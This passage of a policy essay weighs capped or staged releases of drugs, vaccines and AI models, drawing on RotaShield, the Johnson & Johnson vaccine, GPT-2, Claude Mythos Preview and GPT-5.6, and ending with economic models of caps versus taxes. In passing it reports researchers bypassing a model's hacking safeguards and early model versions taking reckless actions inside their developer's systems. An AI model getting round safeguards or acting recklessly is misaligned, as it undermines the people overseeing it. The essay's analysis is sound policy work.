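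Early data may be biased as well as sparse. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compared first and later reports of the same cancer trials, and found that the first reports systematically understated how much more toxic the new drugs were than the treatments they were tested against. It proposes safety reviews after a set amount of total use rather than a set time. A drug that sold ten times as fast as expected would then be reviewed after a tenth of the expected time. This would provide the scheduled checks of a staged cap without stopping sales between them.

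### RotaShield

FDA licensed Wyeth's RotaShield, the first US vaccine against rotavirus, on 31 August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The trials had already raised a concern about intussusception, a bowel blockage that occurs when one part of the bowel folds into another. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants in 27 trials of several candidate vaccines developed the condition, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant.

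Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself. Later studies estimated its excess risk of intussusception at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 11,000 infants, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a group of 7,000 infants would have 0.7 extra cases on average and a 50% chance of at least one. One case would have proved little, because between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 infants develop intussusception in their first year anyway.

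The timing of the trial cases was a better clue. Three of the five came within a week of a dose, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. At New York's normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, 10,054 infants given three doses each would have about 0.3 cases in the weeks following their doses. But nobody had chosen the one-week window in advance, and all five cases followed a second or third dose, while the vaccine's risk later proved to be highest after the first. Wyeth listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect, and CDC's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring.

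VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination between December 1998 and early June 1999, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years. By 7 July it had 15. But CDC estimated that infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and that 14 to 16 infants would have developed intussusception within a week of a dose by chance alone. The number of reports was no higher than chance would produce.

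The CDC was worried because doctors do not report every case, and because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. That timing was not conclusive, since doctors are more likely to link an illness to a vaccine if it begins soon after a dose.

As a condition of the licence, Wyeth was funding a phase 4 study at Kaiser Permanente, a health organisation in northern California. By June 1999 the study covered 9,802 vaccinated infants and had found three cases. The rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 50. The study was far too small for the harm it was meant to detect, but data from Minnesota also suggested a higher risk after vaccination. On 16 July, ten and a half months after licensing, CDC recommended suspending the vaccine, although it described the evidence as inconclusive. The next rotavirus season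 was several months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm.

Larger studies then confirmed the link. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not, and found that the risk three to seven days after the first dose was 37 times the normal risk. Another used the records of 463,277 children and found that it was 30 times the normal risk. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. Since each infant was meant to have three doses, at least half a million had received the vaccine. At a rate of 1 extra case per 10,000 infants, that would mean at least 50 extra cases.

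Yen and colleagues report that after the rotavirus vaccine was withdrawn from the American market, some developing countries were reluctant to test it, although it might have prevented far more deaths there than it caused. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States but an estimated 600,000 worldwide.

The FDA required much larger trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines, with 60,000 to 70,000 infants each, to rule out a risk like RotaShield's. Neither trial found a link with intussusception. After approval, surveillance in several countries did find a link, with about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants. Only about half the infants in each trial received the vaccine, so a risk of that size would have produced about 0.3 to 2 extra cases per trial. Regulators kept both vaccines in use. In Mexico, one of them was estimated to prevent 663 deaths and cause two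 deaths from intussusception among the children born each year.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

FDA authorised the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. In the main trial, 21,895 people received the vaccine and about as many received a placebo, with a median follow-up of eight weeks (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022, *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*). One vaccinated man developed a clot in a vein that drains the brain and had a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. FDA could not tell whether the vaccine was responsible, partly because underlying medical conditions might have explained such events.

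Doctors now call this combination thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome. The US rate was eventually 3.23 reported cases per million doses. At that rate, there was about a 7% chance of even one case in the trial. There was one, which would have suggested a rate of 46 per million, 14 times the later figure. The trial would have needed about 930,000 vaccinated people for a 95% chance of at least one case.

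On 13 April 2021, six weeks after vaccinations with Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine began, CDC and FDA recommended pausing its use. They had six reports of blood clots with low platelets after more than 6.8 million doses (Schuchat and Marks, 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*). Six cases were enough to prompt the pause because clots seldom occur with low platelets, and because European doctors had recently seen the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. At the rate found later, 6.8 million doses would lead to about 22 cases. Some of those had presumably not developed by 13 April, and doctors may have missed others.

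The pause also let the agencies warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. The warning may have helped less than they hoped, since the share of cases that were fatal did not fall afterwards.

By 21 April VAERS had 15 confirmed cases from 7.98 million doses, all in women. The rate was 7.0 per million doses for women under 50 and 0.9 for older women. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes how CDC's advisers weighed the evidence. Their model predicted that resuming vaccination would cause 26 cases over six months and prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume, and the pause ended after ten days.

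Eight million doses had not been enough to show the full risk. Cases later also appeared in men, and the overall rate roughly doubled, from 1.9 per million in April to 3.8 by the end of August. In May 2022, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another one. By then there had been 60 cases and nine deaths after 18.7 million doses, according to NHPR's *FDA limits Johnson & Johnson's COVID vaccine to some people* (2022). The risk had not risen since August, but Americans could easily get vaccines that did not carry it.

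In this case, linked records showed the risk less clearly than spontaneous reports did. *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* used health records from five European countries and the United States, and found only a trend towards higher risk after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The rate may differ between populations. South Africa reported two mild cases among more than 9.5 million recipients, according to *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*.

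| | RotaShield | Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| People who received it in trials | About 7,000 | 21,895 in the main trial |
| Rate of the harm | About 1 extra case per 10,000 infants | 3.2 reported cases per million doses |
| Chance that the trials would show a case caused by the vaccine | About 50% | About 7% |
| Doses given before action | About 1.5 million | More than 6.8 million |
| Time from authorisation to action | 10.5 months | 6.5 weeks |

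### What a cap would have changed

A cap could have revealed RotaShield's risk with fewer injuries. If FDA had limited the vaccine to 100,000 infants at first and required Wyeth to follow every one, chance would have produced a total of about six cases of intussusception in the two weeks after each dose, and the vaccine about ten more. An ordinary significance test would have detected an excess of that size about nine times in ten. In practice, at least half a million infants received the vaccine, largely because monitoring relied on voluntary reports and a phase 4 study with fewer than 10,000 infants.

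The same cap would have been nearly useless for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Among 100,000 people, the chance of even one clot case was 28%, and a single case in the trial had already proved inconclusive. FDA would have had to allow about 1.9 million recipients to expect six cases, the number that led to the pause. Holding the vaccine at that level in the spring of 2021 would also have led to more deaths. By the advisers' estimate, vaccinating each further million people prevented between 60 and 146 deaths, while the clots killed about one person in every two million.

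Unlimited release with good monitoring can therefore find harms of a few per million, which no cap of ordinary size would reveal, and can begin to show who is most at risk. In these two cases, at least half a million infants and nearly seven million adults were exposed before the harm was found. As with natalizumab, the harm was easier to detect because it was so distinctive. Three extra ordinary strokes per million doses would have gone unnoticed among the 90 or so strokes per million Americans that occur in any two weeks. Over all 18.7 million doses, there would have been about 60 extra strokes on top of some 1,700, an increase that could have been chance even if every stroke had been recorded.

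## Limited release of AI models

A limited release of an AI model could reveal more than a limited release of a medicine, and be easier to reverse. A drug maker can't watch every patient or take back a dose, but an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can record what customers ask, tighten the safeguards overnight and cut off any customer it distrusts. It loses these advantages if it lets people download the model. So far, AI companies have published little of what their limited releases revealed about the models.

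### Staged releases before 2026

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it, in stages. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Two larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI limited the capability of the published model but not the number of people who used it.

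When it published the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the second-smallest version. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. The nine months gave researchers time for such studies, but they could have studied the text without a public release. The finding about misuse did depend on the release, but it was weak evidence because OpenAI could not see what people did with the copies they downloaded.

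OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers. In June 2020 it began admitting developers from a waiting list to an API, which let their programs send requests to the model. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, saying that progress on safeguards had made this possible. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, a 2022 post, OpenAI wrote that it had expected disinformation to be the main form of misuse, but the cases it caught included spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI could detect these uses because the requests passed through its servers.

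OpenAI came closer to a numerical cap in 2022, when it planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list for its image generator, DALL·E 2. By May, users had made more than 3 million images. Automated filters had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations of OpenAI's rules. That is at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images, not counting any the filters missed. A regulator could use a figure like that because it measures violations relative to the number of images.

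OpenAI's general approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a system early, watch how people use it and adjust it before the next step. ChatGPT began this way in November 2022 as a "research preview", although anyone could sign up. OpenAI says the main lesson has been that it cannot predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a system. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes starting with strict safeguards and improving them as the company learns from real use. Iterative deployment doesn't require a limit on the number of users. It works only if the company is watching for the right thing, and OpenAI wasn't when it released the GPT-4o update.

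### Claude Mythos Preview

Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos* that the fear behind GPT-2's staged release was vague. Anthropic, by contrast, limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over a specific danger. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it could write programs to exploit them.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the decision to withhold it from general release did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing catastrophic risks. That policy therefore set neither the number of partners nor a test for increasing it. The roughly 50 organisations that received the model had to use it for cybersecurity and agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within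 90 days. The partners' agreements at first required confidentiality, but Anthropic later let them publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, for a total of about 120. It feared misuse and a shortage of computing power for government users such as the National Security Agency, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic disputed the shortage. The fear of misuse was harder to dismiss, because a small group of outsiders had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

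Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose them mainly for how many people depended on their software, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It mentioned several weeks of work with the government, among others, but did not explain what had overcome the objection to a list of 120, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government was satisfied about security, computing power or something else.

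### The executive order and the export controls

On 2 June, the day of that expansion, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are models that the director of the NSA decides have strong enough hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

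The order thus describes a limited release but omits most elements of a cap: how many partners a developer may have, how long they should have exclusive access to the model, and what would justify a wider release. It also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new law from Congress.

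Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a new model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Quartz reported that the company had about 90 minutes' notice.

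The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this basis was strained. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. It also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology.

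The harder legal question is whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers but never receive the model. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and the rules exclude compiled software even though an expert can work back from it to the original code. But a company can use distillation to train a copy of a model on a large number of its answers, so the department could argue that access gives away some of the technology. If access isn't a release, this rule gave the department no authority over access by foreigners in the United States. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the point, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

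The letter acted as a revocation, a mechanism most AI releases lack. The government was responding to a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It objected that nobody could release an advanced model under the standard applied here, because every known safeguard has gaps. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to restrict access to that particular ability.

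On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. These partners were reportedly more than 100 American institutions (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

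### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI limited its release at the government's request; no licence or export order required it to. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

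The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its announcement, OpenAI referred only to "a small group of trusted partners" and did not say how many there were or why there were that many.

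While those customers used the model, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies make their own release decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

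The official was probably right about the law. But the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market two weeks before the preview, and OpenAI could reasonably have wondered what would happen if it refused. OpenAI had begun discussing the release with the administration before that, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation.

The table compares three limited releases by the six elements of a cap, as the companies announced them or reporters described them.

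| Element | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | GPT-5.6 preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Size of the published model | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number, and who set it | Four sizes; OpenAI | About 50, then about 200; Anthropic, after government objections to 120 | About 20; OpenAI and the government |
| Duration | Nine months | No end date | "Coming weeks"; in the event, 13 days |
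| Duty to report | None for users; OpenAI published its own findings | Partners share lessons where they can; Anthropic promised a public report | Government receives customers' names; no public report promised on the preview |
| Rule for raising the limit | A list of factors, without thresholds | None announced | None announced; release followed government tests |
| Rule for revoking access | None possible after publication | None announced, though Anthropic can cut off access | None announced, though OpenAI can cut off access |

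The 2026 releases are weakest in their reporting and their rules for raising the limit. Zoox's exemption has no safety threshold for raising its limit either, but it requires monthly reports.

### Later releases

Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was choosing which organisations would get the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official again denied that the administration approved releases. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The public therefore could not tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it, as Conner pointed out (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). If the framework contains a threshold for wider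 release, outsiders cannot check whether a model met it.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in a similar way on 3 September. It was the first model the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had delayed the release for more safety testing. It gave Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, and planned to offer it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

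By then, companies had moved from restricting whole models to restricting some of their abilities. Everyone can use most of what the model does, and vetted users can have more of the safeguards removed, which is closer to a condition on access than a cap on the number of users. Daybreak has a tier for ordinary defensive work and another for riskier research such as developing exploits, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single list with three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for.

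### What the companies learned about their models

Anthropic published a good deal about how Mythos Preview behaves, but most of it came from tests and from use inside the company. Before employees could use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's systems. It then released the model internally on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. According to the system card, early internal versions occasionally took reckless actions, and internal use exposed problems in Anthropic's safety processes. This internal use was also a limited deployment, and it worked much as one should, because employees were well placed to notice when the model did something strange.

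After 45 days of the external preview, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious in those projects. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious.

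Those figures measure how well the model finds bugs, which helps in judging how dangerous it could be in the hands of a careless or hostile user, but they don't show how safe the preview itself was. In that report and its June announcement, Anthropic did not disclose how much the partners had used the model, how many times anyone had tried to misuse it, or how often it had done something its users didn't want. Even if the partners had no such problems, outsiders could not use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the rate, because they don't know how many times the model was used.

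OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 preview had a safety purpose, which was to learn whether its safeguards would hinder legitimate users. A request to test a company's defences can look much like a request to attack them. Testing this with 20 customers is sensible. If the safeguards wrongly blocked one legitimate request in 1,000, then 100,000 such requests would produce about 100 blocks, more than enough to notice.

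The system card that OpenAI published on 9 July opens with the six most important things to know about the model, none of which is a finding from the preview. One is that the safeguards on Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, which can cause friction for harmless users. OpenAI gave no figure there for how often the preview's customers had experienced this friction, or whether it had fallen since June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. This suggests that the government's tests influenced the release, but CAISI could have run those tests without customers using the model.

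OpenAI made the card's forecasts for ordinary use separately, by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with Sol, as it had for earlier models. It predicted, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy, that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The preview could hardly have tested these predictions, because its customers reached the model through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and companies writing software seldom use it for conversations about subjects such as mental health.

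Releasing a model only to security teams leaves a similar gap in testing. Glasswing partners needed a model that would look for flaws, so their experience could not show how well a filter would stop the public from using it that way. Anthropic planned to refine its filters on a less dangerous model first, as part of a general release. This resembled the staged release of GPT-2, which limited capability instead of users. Gaps still remained after testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had to train a new filter after the Amazon report. The new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in routine coding.

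### Time for defenders

Glasswing looks more successful as a head start for defenders than as a safety test. The useful measures of that head start are how many flaws the partners fix and how long they have before attackers get a similar model.

As of 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool using a weaker model already on general sale, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

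The head start was short. GPT-5.6 reached its first customers 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI rated it competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits, but reported that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers it found bugs without assembling a complete attack. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Any plan to give defenders a fixed head start has to allow for competitors it doesn't bind.

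Giving more organisations access helps only if they can act on what the model finds, and it creates more places from which access could leak. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 organisations, 70% with 120 and 87% with 200. Nobody knows the true figure, but this risk is the strongest reason for the White House to have worried about a longer list. But every critical supplier left out has to face attackers later without the same preparation. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need such tools, too many for any closed list.

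The two purposes also call for different partners. Defenders' time is best spent on the most widely used software, so Anthropic was right to choose the organisations that the most people depend on. Anthropic would have learned more about how the model behaves with ordinary customers from a varied group chosen at random.

### Organisations and exposure

Apple and a small software foundation each count as one organisation on Glasswing's list, so the number of organisations doesn't show how much the model is used. Anthropic's prices give some idea of how much use is possible. It committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, and set later prices at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.) At those prices, a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output would cost 50 cents, so the full $100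 million would cover 200 million such requests. A long scan with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost $37.50, so the same credits would cover about 2.7 million scans.

At Sol's lower prices of $5 and $30 per million tokens, the shorter request costs 11 cents, so one customer with a budget of $1 million could make about 9 million of them. A cap of 20 organisations could therefore allow anything from a few thousand requests to hundreds of millions. In September OpenAI promised Daybreak participants $1 billion in credits, according to SiliconANGLE, ten times what Anthropic had offered in April.

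Because of clustering, additional requests from the same few customers add less evidence than their number suggests, but each still adds fully to the potential harm. An employee of one of the 20 customers who wants to misuse the model, or an intruder in that customer's network, can run it as often as the customer's account allows. Counting organisations therefore understates the possible harm from a preview and makes its evidence look broader than it is.

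AI companies can use a better unit, the token. They already count each customer's tokens for billing, so they know their exposure far more precisely than a regulator knows how many miles a robotaxi fleet has driven. A cap on tokens would be easy to enforce, but it would treat a million tokens of recipe advice the same as a million tokens of exploit code. For cybersecurity, companies could therefore also count the requests that their filters identify as risky. Publishing both numbers would reveal little about any single customer, and it would let readers evaluate a company's statement that nothing went wrong.

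### Published weights

All these limits depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model on their own computers, copy it and share the copies. They can also train it further to remove its safeguards.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot cap the model's use, because it cannot count copies or users. It has no record of what people ask, so it loses the information that a limited release is supposed to produce. It can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch. It also cannot withdraw the model after discovering a problem, the way OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update and Anthropic withdrew Fable. A licence that forbids certain uses restrains only people who care about it. The developer would face the same problems if someone stole the weights. If someone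 only gained unauthorised access to a model on the company's servers, the company could usually shut them out.

One developer can undo another's limit on a model by publishing the weights of a model with similar abilities. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that could identify the same flaws as Fable had in the Amazon report. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. A US export order can stop Americans from offering a hosted model to foreigners, but it cannot recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

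A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model on its own servers to a growing number of users, and publish the weights only if the results are good. Some of this testing has to use a version without safeguards, because some people who download the model will remove the safeguards.

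## How large a cap should be and when to lift it

OpenAI gave no reason for starting the GPT-5.6 preview with about 20 customers, and Congress set the same limit of 2,500 for very different kinds of vehicle. To calculate a cap, a regulator would need to decide how rare a harm it has to rule out and how much harm it would accept while testing for it.

### The smallest useful cap and the largest tolerable one

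By the rule of three, ruling out an event rate of r requires an exposure of about 3/r with no events. Rarer harms therefore take more exposure to rule out, but if the true rate is r, that exposure will cause three events on average, however small r is.

A cap meant to produce this evidence must therefore allow at least 3/r of exposure. To keep the expected harm within H, the number of events the regulator would tolerate, the cap can be no higher than H/w, where w is the highest event rate the regulator thinks plausible before deployment. Both limits can be met only if H is at least 3w/r.

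Suppose a new medicine sometimes injures the liver in a way that doctors can treat. The regulator wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000, which takes 6,000 patients. It thinks the rate could be as high as 1 in 500, and it would accept up to 20 injuries because the drug helps most patients. The upper limit is then 10,000 patients, so any cap from 6,000 to 10,000 would work. If the regulator would accept only 10 injuries, the upper limit would fall to 5,000, and no cap would work because the regulator needs at least 6,000 patients.

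Halting at the first injury would reduce the harm. But if 500 patients start each month and an injury takes two months to appear, 1,000 recent patients will still be at risk, and at the worst plausible rate about two of them will be injured. A limit on new patients per month can therefore matter as much as a limit on the total. Halting at the first injury would also stop many acceptable drugs. A drug that injures only 1 patient in 5,000 has a 70% chance of injuring at least one patient in 6,000.

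For a catastrophic harm, the two limits can be far apart. Suppose an AI model might give someone the help they need to cause a disaster, and the regulator wants to rule out a rate of one disaster per billion conversations. That takes three billion conversations without a disaster. But if the regulator will accept only a 1% chance of a disaster at that rate, it can allow only ten million conversations, 300 times fewer than it needs. The ratio would be the same for a disaster ten times rarer, because both limits would rise tenfold.

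A cap can still limit the harm in such a case, but evidence of safety has to come from tests or from milder events. If only one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to a disaster, the regulator needs to rule out one dangerous answer per million conversations. That takes three million conversations, which the cap allows. But this calculation depends on the ratio of 1,000, which the small deployment cannot check.

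The conflict is less severe when a product replaces something that already causes the same harm. A robotaxi fleet as deadly as human drivers would kill three people on average over the 272 million miles needed for the test, but human drivers would have killed as many over the same distance. The regulator should therefore count only deaths above that baseline as harm from the test.

### Why limit numbers instead of charging for harm

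Instead of capping the number of units, a regulator could tax each vehicle or user, or make the company pay for any damage. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares setting a price with setting a quantity when the regulator does not know a company's costs and cannot keep adjusting its rule. The better choice depends on how steeply the harm and the company's gains change with quantity.

Applied to a fleet, Weitzman's formula becomes:

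advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²(s − m) / 2s²

Here s is how much less each extra vehicle earns than the one before, m is how much more harm it does than the one before, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about earnings. The cap is better if m is larger than s.

Suppose the first vehicle earns either $90,000 or $110,000 a year, with equal probability, and each further vehicle earns $10 less than the one before. Only the company knows which figure is right. The regulator can cap the fleet at 2,500 vehicles or tax each vehicle $75,000 a year. With the tax, the company will run 1,500 vehicles if earnings are low and 3,500 if they are high.

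If every vehicle does $75,000 of harm, those fleet sizes are the best ones, and the tax is worth $5 million a year more than the cap. If instead each extra vehicle does $30 more harm than the one before, reaching $75,000 for the 2,500th, the best fleets are 2,250 and 2,750 vehicles, and the cap is worth $10 million a year more than the tax. Ordinary crashes are closer to the first case, while robotaxis blocking each other are closer to the second because blockages multiply as a fleet grows.

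Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs, it makes caps and prices worse by the same amount. This weakens the usual argument for caps, which starts from the fact that nobody knows how dangerous the product is. Weitzman did think that planners who were unsure of the slopes would often prefer quantities, to avoid "very bad planning mistakes". But the formula can also strongly favour prices. For climate change, Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price-based policy would produce several times the expected net benefit of a quantity-based one.

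The argument for a cap is stronger if the company and the regulator disagree about the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than society and that the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Suppose a user will pay $30 for an AI model, the regulator expects $50 of harm to others per user, and the developer expects $5. Even if the developer has to pay for all the harm, it expects to make $25 per user, so it releases the model. The regulator expects a net loss of $20 per user.

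Taxing the expected harm in advance doesn't fully solve this problem, because the right tax depends on what the developer believes. A developer can lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is. A numerical limit doesn't require knowing what the developer believes, and it still works if the damage would exceed what the developer can pay. In a model of liability for AI products, Chen and colleagues likewise find that rules limiting extreme risks can do better than liability.

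Guerreiro and colleagues evaluate welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so they assume that an optimistic developer is mistaken. They acknowledge that liability works well if developers know much more than regulators and the two sides disagree little. In an earlier version of the work, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither testing nor approval was enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. A regulator can cap a company's fleet and still hold the company liable for harm.

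### Setting a quota when the developer knows more

Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose model recommends a fixed fee and a hard quota, show how to calculate both. Suppose the developer and the regulator agree that a technology has a 60% chance of being beneficial. If it is beneficial, deploying it to level l is worth l to each of them. If it is harmful, the developer loses l, but the regulator also counts the damage to others and puts the loss at l + l²/1,000.

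Without a rule, the developer expects to gain 0.2 from each extra level, so it never chooses to stop. At level 5,000, the regulator would expect a loss of 9,000. The best quota is 500, the level that maximises the two parties' combined expected gain. The fee is 100, which is the developer's whole expected gain at that level, so the developer is only just willing to take part.

The proof has two steps. First, if the developer learns nothing along the way, it and the regulator can expect to gain at most 100 in total, so no rule can guarantee the regulator more than that. Second, the fee and quota guarantee the regulator 100, because whatever the developer learns, it either reaches the quota, as it would have anyway, or stops early, which the regulator would also want.

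A constant tax on each extra level gives no such guarantee, because the developer can still become just confident enough to pay the tax and continue. A tax that rises steeply enough can prevent this, but then it works much like a quota.

In the version where the quota can change, the regulator learns too, and the developer knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more. At each level, the regulator weighs what it expects to learn from further development against the risk. In the example, if its confidence rose to 80% and it expected to learn nothing more, it would raise the quota to 3,000. If its confidence fell to 55%, it would lower the quota to 222, and a developer already past that level would have to stop where it was.

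Koh and Sanguanmoo assume irreversible development, a shared starting belief, a more cautious regulator and a focus on the worst case. They also assume that payments cannot depend on the harm that eventually occurs. Allowing limited payments after harm reduces the problem but does not remove it.

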